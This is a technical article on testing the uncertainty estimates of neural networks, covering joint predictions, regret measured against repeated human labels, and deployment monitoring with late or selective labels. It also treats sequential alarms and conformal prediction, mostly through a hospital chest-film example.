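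The joint log loss is minus the logarithm of the joint probability given to the labels that occurred. For two tosses of the coin with identical sides, the honest prediction has a loss of 0.69, while a prediction that treats the coin as fair has a loss of 1.39. For two tosses of the fair coin, the honest prediction has a loss of 1.39, but a prediction that the tosses must agree has an infinite loss half the time. The honest prediction for each coin now has the lower expected loss.

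Two tosses give information about the spread of a belief but not its whole shape. Suppose one coin's chance of heads could be anything from 0% to 100%, all equally likely, and another's is either 21.1% or 78.9%, also equally likely. Two tosses of either coin match two thirds of the time. The probabilities of the results differ between the coins only when each is tossed at least four times.

Joint predictions also matter for decisions. If a prize goes to anyone who wins exactly one of two bets on separate tosses of the coin with identical sides, betting once on heads and once on tails always wins it. Someone who gives each toss the correct 50% but treats the tosses as independent thinks every pair of bets has a 50% chance of the prize, so they might bet on heads twice, which never wins it. Osband and colleagues prove a general version, in which perfect predictions of each label separately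 lead to decisions no better than random guessing. Good joint predictions prevent this, because if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the expected joint log loss exceeds its minimum by $d$, the expected reward is within $\sqrt{2d}$ of the best possible.

This test needs related inputs, which are rare in a random sample. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a bag of coins, each with its own unknown bias. If each of ten tosses uses a coin drawn at random from a bag of 1,000, the chance that any coin appears twice is about 4%. If no coin repeats, someone who learns about each coin from its earlier tosses makes the same predictions as someone who treats all tosses as independent. In a simple simulated problem with five input features, the best possible predictor's error was still more than half that of an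 uninformed one, even on groups of 10,000 random inputs.

Repeating a single input fixes this, but then a predictor that wrongly assumes all coins in the bag share one bias would get a perfect score. Osband and colleagues therefore use what they call dyadic sampling, picking two inputs at random and drawing all ten test inputs from those two. On ten small data sets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, seven tuned methods showed no significant differences in ordinary log loss but large ones in joint log loss. The joint results had a correlation of 0.94 with results on artificial data. On ImageNet, the 2021 paper's own method, which adds a small extra network to a trained one, had a better joint log loss than an ensemble of 100 networks.

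The test implicitly assumes that labels contain no randomness. Real data sets usually have one label per image, so the test repeats that label each time the image appears. Suppose half of all people call a drawing a rabbit, and the data set happens to record "rabbit". If the test shows the drawing five times, all five labels are "rabbit". A network that correctly treats five people's answers as independent 50/50 choices gets a loss of 3.47, while one that wrongly expects everybody to agree, but doesn't know on which answer, gets 0.69. The test therefore gives a better score to the network that mistakes ambiguity for ignorance.

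Osband and colleagues argue that identical images in common benchmarks almost always get the same label. That is reasonable for handwritten digits but less so for ImageNet, where many photographs contain objects from several classes. Because a network could exploit exact copies, they repeated the ImageNet test with randomly cropped and flipped ones and got similar results. These copies kept the original label, though, so the problem with ambiguous images remained. Artificial data avoid this problem because the true probabilities are known. But researchers have to train every method again for each artificial data set, and real films may not resemble data generated by small random networks.

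"Joint" has another meaning in this literature. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, recommend modelling the joint distribution of an input and its label, so that the model also estimates how plausible the input is. They argue that this captures every relevant source of uncertainty. But this distribution involves only one label per input, so it would be identical for the two coins. It could help identify a misfiled knee X-ray, but it can't replace a joint prediction of several labels.

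### Expensive references

Evaluators can also calculate how uncertain a network should be, given its training data. Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which assigns a plausibility to each setting of the weights before training, and uses the data to update the prior to a posterior. Each plausible setting gives its own prediction, so the posterior gives a second-order prediction for any input. Evaluators can use this as a reference for judging a method that needs less computation, such as dropout.

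A modern network has millions of weights, so nobody can calculate the posterior exactly. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) approximates it with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a procedure that moves through the possible weights and visits the more plausible ones more often. Its samples would follow the true posterior if it ran forever, but any finite run gives an approximation. The study used all the training data at every step and spread the work over hundreds of TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, which makes the method practical for research but not for routine checks.

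The comparison also doesn't test the prior. Suppose a coin with identical sides lands heads. Someone who had considered only two-headed and two-tailed coins now gives heads a probability of 100% on the next toss. Someone who had also considered a fair coin, and thought all three equally likely, now gives it 83%. Both applied Bayes' rule correctly to the same toss. A match with the reference shows that a method performs the inference well, but the posterior may still be a poor guide to the films.

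A third reference comes from repeated training. Paplhám and colleagues describe work by Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), who drew many data sets from an artificial process with known probabilities and trained models on each. This reveals two kinds of error, variance and bias. If the true chance of pneumonia is 60% and the retrained models predict 40%, 45% and 50%, the variance is the spread of those predictions, and the bias is the 15-point gap between their average and the truth. According to Paplhám and colleagues, this work shows that second-order methods capture only part of the variance and none of the bias.

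The result supports the earlier warning that an ensemble's members can agree on a wrong answer. The method again requires many training runs, and the researcher has to assume that the artificial process resembles the real one. On real chest films, the researcher would not know the true 60% and so could not detect the bias.

### Fifty opinions per picture

Paplhám and colleagues take a more direct approach, using real pictures that many people have labelled. If 45 of 50 people call a picture a cat and five call it a dog, the reference probabilities are 90% and 10%. The evaluator can then calculate the network's regret on that picture, which is how much its expected loss exceeds that of the best possible predictor. With $p$ for the reference probabilities and $q$ for the network's, the regret is as follows.

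| Loss | Expected loss of the best predictor | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$ | $\sum_k p_k \ln (p_k/q_k)$ |
| Brier score | $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$ | $\sum_k (q_k - p_k)^2$ |
| Right or wrong | One minus the largest $p_k$ | The largest $p_k$ minus the $p_k$ of the predicted class |

If the network gives "cat" a probability of 55%, its regret is 0.29 under log loss and 0.245 under the Brier score. If only the predicted class is scored, its regret is zero, because it still chooses the most likely class.

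Regret is a reasonable target for epistemic uncertainty because several common scores estimate it. For an ensemble, the part of the entropy that researchers interpret as epistemic equals the expected log-loss regret if the members are a fair sample from the posterior. With repeated labels for each picture, researchers can check such an estimate one picture at a time.

The drawback is the amount of labelling required. CIFAR-10H, the largest source of repeated labels in the study, has about fifty for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, or about half a million judgements. Radiologists would have to make 15,000 readings to label just 300 chest films fifty times each.

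Even fifty labels leave some error in the reference. Under the Brier score, random variation in $n$ labels adds $(1 - \sum_k p_k^2)/n$ to the measured regret on average. If people are evenly split between two classes on a picture, the addition is 0.01 with fifty labels but 0.1 with five. Measured regret is therefore too high on average for ambiguous pictures, especially in data sets with few labels per picture.

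Using people's repeated answers as the ground truth assumes that they have the same distribution as the outcome of interest. Suppose 10% of patients with a certain kind of film have early pneumonia that no one can see. All fifty readers might answer "normal". A network that correctly gives pneumonia a 10% chance would then have a positive measured regret, while a network that gives it 0% would have none. Repeated opinions, though a good reference for predicting what readers will say, are therefore a less certain one for predicting disease.

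### Fourteen methods, four tasks

Paplhám and colleagues used these references to test whether the usual ways of grading epistemic uncertainty agree. They compared fourteen methods, including Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles, evidential networks and a Laplace approximation of the last layer. To grade a method by regret, they withheld the inputs with the highest epistemic scores, averaged the regret on the rest, and repeated this for every share of withheld inputs. They scaled the area under the resulting curve so that 0 represents the best possible ordering of the inputs and 1 represents a random one.

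They then graded the same methods on three standard tasks: OOD detection, selective prediction and active learning. In active learning, the score determines which images people label next, and the network trains again with the new labels. All the other tasks used the same networks.

The table shows the Spearman rank correlation between each task's ranking of the methods and the regret ranking under log loss, or under absolute error for ages. A correlation of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Where selective prediction has two numbers, the first is for networks trained on the full distribution of people's answers, and the second is for networks trained on one label per image.

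| Data | Regret, two training runs | OOD detection | Active learning | Selective prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.93 | 0.18 near, 0.04 far | 0.18 | 0.96 (one label) |
| DCIC, median | 0.71 | 0.21 | −0.06 | 0.81 / 0.88 |
| Of these, Treeversity#6 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.25 / 0.98 |
| APPA-REAL | 0.92 | 0.64 near, 0.47 far | −0.08 | 0.92 / 0.90 |

DCIC consists of eight real image collections, with subjects such as plankton, tree species and microscope slides. The median excludes three collections in which the regret rankings from two training runs did not agree reliably. APPA-REAL contains photographs of faces, each with several people's guesses of the age of the person shown.

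With only fourteen methods, a rank correlation below about 0.54 could easily be due to chance, so 0.18 doesn't prove that regret and detection are unrelated. But the correlation of 0.93 between two training runs shows that the CIFAR-10H regret ranking is stable, and the weak agreement between regret and detection recurs on most of the other data. A method's detection rank is therefore a poor guide to its regret rank, though detection of ages was a partial exception.

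In active learning, the pictures where a network is furthest from the truth are not necessarily the most useful ones to label. Paplhám and colleagues tested this by using the true regret to select pictures. Compared with random selection, this was about as good or worse on DCIC, and 2.8% to 7.5% better on the face photographs. On both, standard scores such as entropy generally worked better than the true regret. A label is most valuable when it improves predictions on many other inputs. A strangely exposed film may have a high regret, but learning its diagnosis would hardly help with other films.

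The agreement between selective prediction and regret depends more on the data than on the tasks. Selective prediction requires finding the inputs with the highest total expected loss, and regret is part of that loss. On CIFAR-10H, regret made up 69% of the total, and the two ranked the pictures almost identically (correlation 0.99), so a score that was good at finding high regret had to be good at finding high total loss. Training on people's full answers reduces the regret, so a larger share of the remaining loss is unavoidable. On Treeversity#6, this lowered the correlation between the two rankings to 0.25.

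Given these results, selective prediction is a useful substitute for regret when a network still has much to learn and each input has only one label, but it becomes a less reliable substitute as the network improves. It is also practical, because a hospital can run it on ordinary labelled films.

Regret depends on the loss, so it doesn't provide a single ground truth either. On CIFAR-10H, rankings of methods by regret under two different losses had correlations of only 0.25 to 0.44. Under the Brier score and the right-or-wrong loss, the correlation between regret and OOD detection ranged from 0.22 to 0.53. Two definitions of regret can therefore be about as weakly correlated with each other as regret is with OOD detection, which makes it hard to say that one method has the best epistemic uncertainty overall.

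The comparison also unfairly favors the reference predictor, which is given the class probabilities and isn't limited to what a network can represent. Measured regret therefore includes errors from an unsuitable architecture or unfinished training, as well as from missing data. More data might not remove all of this regret, so it is broader than epistemic uncertainty in the usual sense. Paplhám and colleagues acknowledge this and call what they measure "operational epistemic uncertainty". Their study also used only one architecture per data set, with three training runs, or five for the faces.

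### Do the two estimates measure different things?

Many methods report separate aleatoric and epistemic scores. A hospital could use the aleatoric score to decide when to order another kind of scan and the epistemic score to decide when to collect more training films, but only if the two scores measure different things.

*Benchmarking uncertainty disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested nineteen methods on OOD detection, selective prediction, calibration and label-noise estimation. Paplhám and colleagues report that different methods did best at different tasks. The aleatoric and epistemic scores also had rank correlations of at least 0.78 on standard benchmarks, and Mucsányi and colleagues concluded that both scores capture the same notion of uncertainty. Similarly, Aldomà and colleagues found that the epistemic score rose with the aleatoric one in an ensemble of five networks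 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a mixture of CIFAR-10 images and house numbers.

Paplhám and colleagues object that the true quantities may be correlated too. Networks often make their largest errors on ambiguous pictures, so a picture with a high unavoidable loss tends to have a high regret. On CIFAR-10H, the correlation between the true quantities was 0.87, and perfect estimates would have the same correlation. A correlation of 0.78 between estimates is therefore not a sign of failure on such data.

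The objection is correct, but it doesn't show that current methods succeed. Some of their results on CIFAR-10H suggest the opposite.

| Method | Error in ranking by regret (0 is perfect, 1 is random) | Correlation between its aleatoric and epistemic scores |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 0.15 | 0.999 |
| Laplace approximation, last layer | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Monte Carlo dropout (10% switched off) | 0.54 | 0.81 |
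| Natural posterior network | 1.86 | −0.63 |

The evidential network was the best of the fourteen at ranking pictures by regret, despite the criticism of its training loss. But its epistemic and aleatoric scores put the pictures in practically the same order, and the aleatoric score ranked them by regret equally well, so its success can't be evidence that it separates ignorance from ambiguity. The result also may not carry over to other data. Hofman and colleagues, whose software supplied the methods, found that evidential networks did worse than a single ordinary network at selective prediction on ImageNet, though that test also counted the networks' accuracy, which the scaled area largely leaves out.

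A fairer test needs data on which the true quantities differ. Paplhám and colleagues imagine a user who wants to limit both the total expected loss and the regret on the answered inputs. They prove that the best rule withholds inputs for which

$$(1-\lambda)\,A + \lambda E$$

is above a threshold. $A$ is the unavoidable loss, $E$ is the regret, and $\lambda$ lies between 0.5 and 1, depending on the limits. At 0.5 the rule is ordinary selective prediction, and at 1 only the regret counts. A method with accurate estimates of both $A$ and $E$ could follow the best rule for any limits, while a single score generally could not.

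Two of the DCIC collections, Pig and Treeversity#6, allow this test because the total loss and the regret order their pictures differently. For each method, the researchers measured the distance from the best possible results, on a scale where 1 is a random order. The median distance was 0.40 on Pig and 0.28 on Treeversity#6. Combining a method's two scores reduced its distance by a median of only 4% on Pig and 9% on Treeversity#6, compared with using the better score alone. The researchers chose the combinations on the test data, so the reductions would, if anything, be smaller in use.

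Mucsányi and colleagues' conclusion therefore seems roughly right for current methods, even though a high correlation alone was weak evidence for it. It rests on few data sets, because a suitable one must include two kinds of picture. On the first, people and the network are both evenly split between two classes, so the log loss is 0.69 and the regret is zero. On the second, everybody agrees on the class but the network gives it a probability of only 55%, so the loss is 0.60 and all of it is regret. The first picture therefore has the higher loss but the lower regret. A test set with few such pairs can't show whether a network's two scores are more useful than one.

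## Why is uncertainty hard to test once a system is deployed?

To test a network's uncertainty once it is in use, an evaluator needs correct answers for a random sample of current cases. In medical imaging, for example, collecting fifty opinions on each image is impractical, and even a single trusted diagnosis may come late or never. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists missing ground truth and the difficulty of detecting drift among the barriers to monitoring. Statistical methods can produce useful estimates from a few labels, but only if the evaluator knows how those cases came to be labeled.

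### Late labels

The network reads a chest film in seconds, but the diagnosis may depend on a laboratory culture or a month of follow-up. Suppose the hospital reads 200 films a day and waits 30 days for each diagnosis. If a fault begins today, the network will make about 6,000 predictions before the first label can reveal it.

The labels that arrive first can also be misleading. In a set of US consumer-finance complaints used in *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026), the labels for one day's complaints arrive on different days. The same could happen at the hospital. Suppose the network gives 100 patients a 70% probability of pneumonia, and 70 of them have it. After a week, the laboratory has confirmed pneumonia in 42 of the 70, but doctors have ruled it out in only 3 of the other 30, because ruling it out takes longer. Of the 45 patients with labels,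 93% have pneumonia, so a perfectly calibrated network's probabilities appear far too low. The hospital can avoid this error by waiting until nearly all of a day's labels are in, but then it learns about faults even later.

### Labels for some cases only

A lender finds out whether applicants repay only if it grants them a loan. If it accepts only applicants whose predicted probability of repayment is at least 80%, it has no outcomes to check a prediction of 60% against. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives bail as another example, since courts observe reoffending only among the defendants they release.

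Selective labels can mislead even when there are many of them. Suppose a network gives each of 100 defendants a 30% risk of reoffending, and 30 of them would reoffend if released. A judge, using information from court that the network lacks, releases 60 of them, and 12 reoffend. Of the 40 detained, 18 would have reoffended if released. The court's records of reoffending cover only the released defendants and show a rate of 20%, so the network seems to overstate the risk, even though its prediction is calibrated for the full group.

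A lender can obtain the missing labels by granting a small random share of the loans it would otherwise refuse, but a court could hardly release people at random for the same purpose.

### Predictions that change the outcome

Suppose the network predicts that each of 100 patients has a 70% risk of getting worse. Their doctors treat them early, and only 20 get worse. The network seems to have overstated the risk by 50 percentage points, but without the warning 70 might have got worse. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, raises this problem for clinical systems. A comparison group whose doctors never see the prediction would show how many patients get worse without the warning, but ethical and regulatory rules may forbid one.

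A network can also look better than it is when its output influences the labels used to test it. If a radiologist sees "pneumonia, 95%" before writing the report that the hospital uses as the label, the report may agree with the network partly because of that prediction. *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* (2025), from the UK medicines and medical devices regulator (MHRA), describes a monitoring dashboard on trial in two hospitals. One of its three measures is how often staff agree with the AI, which is meant to show whether they defer to it too readily. But 98% agreement could mean that the network is excellent or that nobody is checking it. The hospital could distinguish the two by having a second radiologist read a random sample of films without seeing the network's output.

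### Changing conditions and changing software

By the time a month's labels are complete, the inputs, the system or both may have changed. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, relies on cameras alone. Its degradation detector is supposed to warn the driver when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras' view, so it serves the same purpose as an alarm for unfamiliar inputs. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

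Tesla began work on an update to the detector in June 2024, and its analysis suggests the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. But the regulator didn't know when the update had reached the cars or which cars had it, so it was unclear how well the earlier crashes reflected the current system. Tesla also reported "internal data and labeling limitations" that prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the regulator believes some may be missing from the count.

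In July 2026, NHTSA asked for the software version in each crash, the system's performance in fog, smoke and glare, and a description of any conditions it can't recognise (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*). The defect is still only alleged. To estimate how often the detector fails, NHTSA would also need to know how many drives through similar conditions had a timely warning.

### Small groups in a good average

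Suppose a network gives 90% confidence to every X-ray. It is right on 91% of adults' X-rays and 41% of children's, and children make up 2% of patients. Its overall accuracy is 90%, which matches its confidence, so it appears perfectly calibrated. A random audit of 300 X-rays would include only about six from children.

Participants in the MHRA workshop noted that a change affecting only some groups of patients may go unnoticed, because the dashboard doesn't include demographic data. Hospitals' records of these data are also often incomplete.

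### How many labels does it take?

A network that states 99.9% confidence implies an error rate of 0.1%. Suppose an evaluator labels $n$ such predictions at random and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 0.1%, the chance of this would be $0.999^n$, which falls below 5% at

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

It takes about 3,000 labelled cases without an error to show with 95% confidence that a network's error rate is below 0.1%. If one error turns up, about 4,700 cases are needed. Even a network with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without an error.

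The 3,000 cases must all come from the group the claim is about. If children are 1% of patients, a random audit of 3,000 films includes about 30 films of children, and finding no errors in those 30 is still compatible with an error rate of 9.5%.

It is even harder to test how well a detector catches unfamiliar (OOD) inputs. Suppose the hospital wants 300 OOD films, enough to estimate the share its detector catches to within about 5 percentage points. If 0.1% of all films are OOD, a random audit must go through about 300,000 films to find them, which takes more than 800 hours at ten seconds a film. Checking only the films that the detector flags takes far less time, though most of the flags will be false alarms, but then the hospital can't tell how many OOD films the detector missed.

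### Choosing which films to label

One way to save labels is to ask doctors only about the films on which the network is least certain. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), a position paper, suggests prioritizing cases with high uncertainty because models often perform badly on them. This may expose some faults quickly, but it can't show whether the network's confident predictions are correct as often as its confidence implies.

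Suppose the network has classified 1,000 films, 900 with high confidence and 100 with low confidence. It is wrong on 18 of the high-confidence films and 30 of the low-confidence ones, an overall error rate of 4.8%. The hospital can label only 100 films. If it labels the 100 low-confidence ones, it finds an error rate of 30% and misses all 18 confident errors, which the doctors were least likely to question.

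If it instead labels 50 random films from each group, it will find on average one error in the high-confidence group and 15 in the low-confidence group. The raw error rate of 16% is still much too high. But each labelled film represents 18 films in the first group and two in the second, so the corrected estimate is (1 × 18 + 15 × 2)/1,000, or 4.8%.

This correction works for any selection rule with known probabilities. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the hospital labels film $i$, and let $L_i$ be 1 if the network is wrong on it and 0 otherwise. If the hospital divides each labelled film's $L_i$ by $\pi_i$, the expected value of the estimate is

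$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{labelled}} \frac{L_i}{\pi_i}\right] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i\,\frac{L_i}{\pi_i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i$$

which is the error rate on all $N$ films. The estimate is unbiased however poor the uncertainty scores are, provided that every film has some chance of selection.

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, use a version in which the evaluator picks films one at a time and can let earlier labels guide later choices. Suppose the evaluator will label $M$ films in total, and the film picked at step $m$ had probability $q_m$ of selection at that step. Let $u_m$ be the probability it would have had if all the films still unlabelled were equally likely, which is one divided by their number. The film's loss then gets the weight

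$$w_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\cdot\frac{u_m - q_m}{q_m}$$

In an ordinary random audit, $q_m$ equals $u_m$ and every weight is 1. A film less likely to be picked than in a random audit has a weight above 1.

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. Suppose the network is very confident about a film but wrong. Choosing which films to audit by the network's uncertainty gives that film a tiny chance of selection and a huge weight if it is selected. Most audits will miss it and slightly underestimate the network's error, while the rare audit that includes it will greatly overestimate the error. Kossen and colleagues trained an ordinary network on 250 pictures of clothing and found that choosing test pictures by the network's own entropy gave worse estimates than choosing at random.

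An ensemble flagged most of the confident errors that a single network's entropy had missed. When Kossen and colleagues used an ensemble to choose which pictures to label, they needed about a quarter as many labels as a random audit on CIFAR-10 and clothing pictures, and about half as many on CIFAR-100. They also gave every picture a minimum chance of selection, so that no weight could become extreme. But these test pictures resembled the training data. After a shift, an ensemble may make the same confident errors as the network, so the hospital should still pick some of its films purely at random.

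### A few labels and many predictions

The hospital can also make use of the films it doesn't label. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, average a cheap prediction $f$ over $N$ unlabelled cases, then subtract the average error of that prediction on $n$ labelled ones:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde x_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(f(x_j) - y_j\big)$$

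To estimate a network's accuracy on new films, we can correct its average confidence using a small labeled sample. Suppose its average confidence is 90% on 100,000 new films. On 500 random films with labels, its average confidence is 89% and its accuracy is 81%, so its confidence is 8 points too high. Subtracting 8 points from 90% gives an estimated accuracy of 82%. The estimate is unbiased because the expected confidence is added once and subtracted once, which leaves only the true accuracy.

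The 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where $\sigma^2$ stands for a variance. With many unlabelled films the second term is tiny, so the gain depends on whether $f - y$ varies less than $y$ does. Consider again the two calibrated models that were each right on 80 of 100 cases. Model A gave every case the same confidence, so its confidence saves no labels. Model B separated easy cases from hard ones, which lowers the variance from 0.16 to 0.126 and saves about a fifth of the labels.

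A poor $f$ can make the interval wider than the labels alone would. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes how to prevent this by multiplying $f$ by a constant in both terms. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed constant, and with a suitable one its variance is no greater than that of the estimate from labels alone. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) combines the method with selective labelling. The combination needed substantially fewer labels for reliable intervals than earlier methods did.

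The network's confidence is little help in checking whether it is right on 90% of the films to which it gives about 90% confidence, because its confidence hardly varies among those films. The hospital would need another prediction of the diagnosis that is easy to obtain. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes a system by Coombs and colleagues in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' written reports. These substitute labels contain errors, but the hospital could correct for them using a random sample of careful diagnoses and the same formula.

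The method requires the labelled and unlabelled films to come from the same distribution. If the hospital replaced its scanner in March, labels from January may give the wrong correction for films from June.

### Has the uncertainty changed, or only the inputs?

Many monitoring tools watch a model's inputs and outputs, because those are available immediately. But a change in them doesn't show that the model's confidence has become wrong, and the tools can miss confidence that becomes wrong without such a change.

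| What happens at the hospital | Do the films look different as a group? | Is the confidence now wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| A new scanner makes films darker, and the network copes | Yes | No |
| An epidemic makes pneumonia more common | Yes | Yes |
| Doctors begin to require a laboratory test before they record pneumonia | No | Yes |

The dashboard in the MHRA workshop tracks the quality of the inputs, the AI's outputs and its agreement with staff. Participants stressed that the dashboard can reveal a hazard but "cannot determine if an error has occurred", so someone has to investigate each alert.

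With labels, the hospital can test for the harm directly. But if it runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every week, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing is wrong. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes sequential alarms, which limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period. They respond only when the error, or another chosen loss, rises by more than a tolerated amount, and they require no assumption about the kind of shift.

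The same mathematics gives a simple alarm for overconfidence. Start with the number 1. For each labelled film, multiply it by the network's confidence $c$ if the network was right, and by $1 + c$ if it was wrong. If the confidence is calibrated, the expected factor is

$$c \cdot c + (1-c)(1+c) = 1$$

so the number has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The hospital can therefore check it after every film and raise the alarm at 20. If the network is 90% confident but right only 75% of the time, the alarm goes off after about 40 labelled films on average. The weakness of this simple version is that the number shrinks while all is well, so a fault that begins after a year takes much longer to detect. Restarting the count every month would help, but each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm.

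*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) tracks estimated errors instead of real ones. Its alarms are only as reliable as those estimates, which no method can keep accurate under every shift. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses some labels to correct the estimates.

### Conformal prediction

The hospital could also have the network output a prediction set, a list of classes meant to include the correct one. Coverage is the share of sets that include the correct class. In *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2020) built such sets by adding classes until their total probability reached 95%. Some methods had good coverage on familiar data, but coverage dropped when the data shifted.

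Conformal prediction uses labelled films to choose the size of the sets, and it guarantees their coverage under one condition. For a target of 90%, the common "split" version works like this:

1. Take 99 labelled films that played no part in training.
2. Score each film by one minus the probability that the network gave to the correct class.
3. Find the 90th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.75.
4. For a new film, list every class whose score would be at most 0.75, meaning every class with a probability of at least 25%.

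The film with probabilities of 0.705 for pneumonia, 0.260 for normal and 0.035 for collapsed lung gets the set "pneumonia or normal".

The condition, called exchangeability, is that every order of the 99 old films and the new one is equally likely. The new film's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The film's set contains the correct class if the score is in one of the first 90 places, so the probability is 90% (or a little more if there are ties). The guarantee holds even if the network is badly overconfident, although the sets may have to be large.

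The 90% is an average over both patients and possible sets of 99 films. For one particular set, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 points.

An average over patients can hide much worse results for some of them. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose statements are right for 95% of patients overall but for none under 25. This can happen if 4% of patients are under 25 and the statements are right for 99% of the others.

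Without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee coverage for each individual input unless its answers are uselessly vague. When a method predicts a number from continuous inputs, such a guarantee makes the expected width of its intervals infinite at almost every input. This is because hardly any input occurs twice, so the data can't rule out that outcomes behave differently at a given input.

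Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker goal of 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to achieve this is to use intervals with 99.5% coverage overall. Only 0.5% of all intervals then miss, so even if every miss falls in one such group, at most 5% of that group's intervals miss. But these intervals are very wide, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better when the guarantee must cover every possible group of that size.

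Choosing the groups in advance is more practical. The hospital could run the four steps separately for adults and children. With a target of 95%, it would need at least 19 labelled films of children before the children's sets could leave out any class, and many more for a stable threshold. It would also have to know beforehand that age was the division that mattered.

### Coverage when the data drift

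Exchangeability fails when the new patients differ from the old ones. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) applied conformal prediction to five models of chronic kidney disease, with a target coverage of 90%. Four of the five met the target on test data from the original source. On a second group of patients, used as a stress test, coverage was between 20.6% and 24.7% for all five.

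*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) restores the guarantee under covariate shift. As in importance weighting, it weights each old film by how much more common such films have become. If difficult films are now more common, their high scores count for more, so the threshold rises and the sets grow. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) handles label shift in the same way, with weights for classes. The guarantee holds exactly only if the shift is of the assumed kind and the weights are correct. Under covariate shift, every kind of new input must also have been possible among the old ones (*KMM-CP*, 2026).

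*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) requires no assumption about the shift but needs a steady supply of labels. It adjusts the allowed miss rate $\alpha_t$ after each film:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $\gamma$ is the step size, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the correct class and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$ and so makes the next set larger. Adding up the steps over $T$ films gives

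$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}$$

Since $\alpha_t$ stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as the number of films grows, whatever the data. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.01, the miss rate is certain to be within 9.1 percentage points of the target after 1,000 films and within 0.91 points after 10,000.

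This guarantee covers only the long-run average. A procedure that lists all the classes for nine of every ten films and none for the tenth also has 90% coverage, but its sets are useless. Coverage could also be poor for a month after a new scanner arrives, as long as it is higher later. If the hospital learns the diagnoses of only some patients, the guarantee applies only to them.

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) points out that late feedback helps only if it is still informative about the current case. If diagnoses take 30 days, the hospital will keep enlarging its prediction sets for a month before it sees the effect of the first adjustment, and by then the sets may be far larger than necessary. If a faulty scanner caused the misses, the hospital may have repaired it weeks before the sets reach their largest size.

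## What changes when the network is a language model or an agent?

Suppose the hospital replaces its classifier with a language model, a network that writes text, and asks it what a chest film shows. The model writes "consolidation in the left lower lobe, probably infectious", and the recorded diagnosis is "pneumonia". A radiologist would accept the answer, but a program that looks for matching words would mark it wrong. With free text, a person or program has to grade each answer, and the grader's mistakes can change which uncertainty score appears to perform best.

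Language models also learn from vast collections of text that their developers often don't disclose, so it is hard to tell which inputs are out-of-distribution. An agent, a model that acts by clicking or running commands, takes many steps to finish a task, so its uncertainty may concern one click, the plan behind it, or whether the whole task will succeed.

### Scores for generated text

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it chose gives the sequence probability of the answer:

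$$p(\text{answer}) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_i$$

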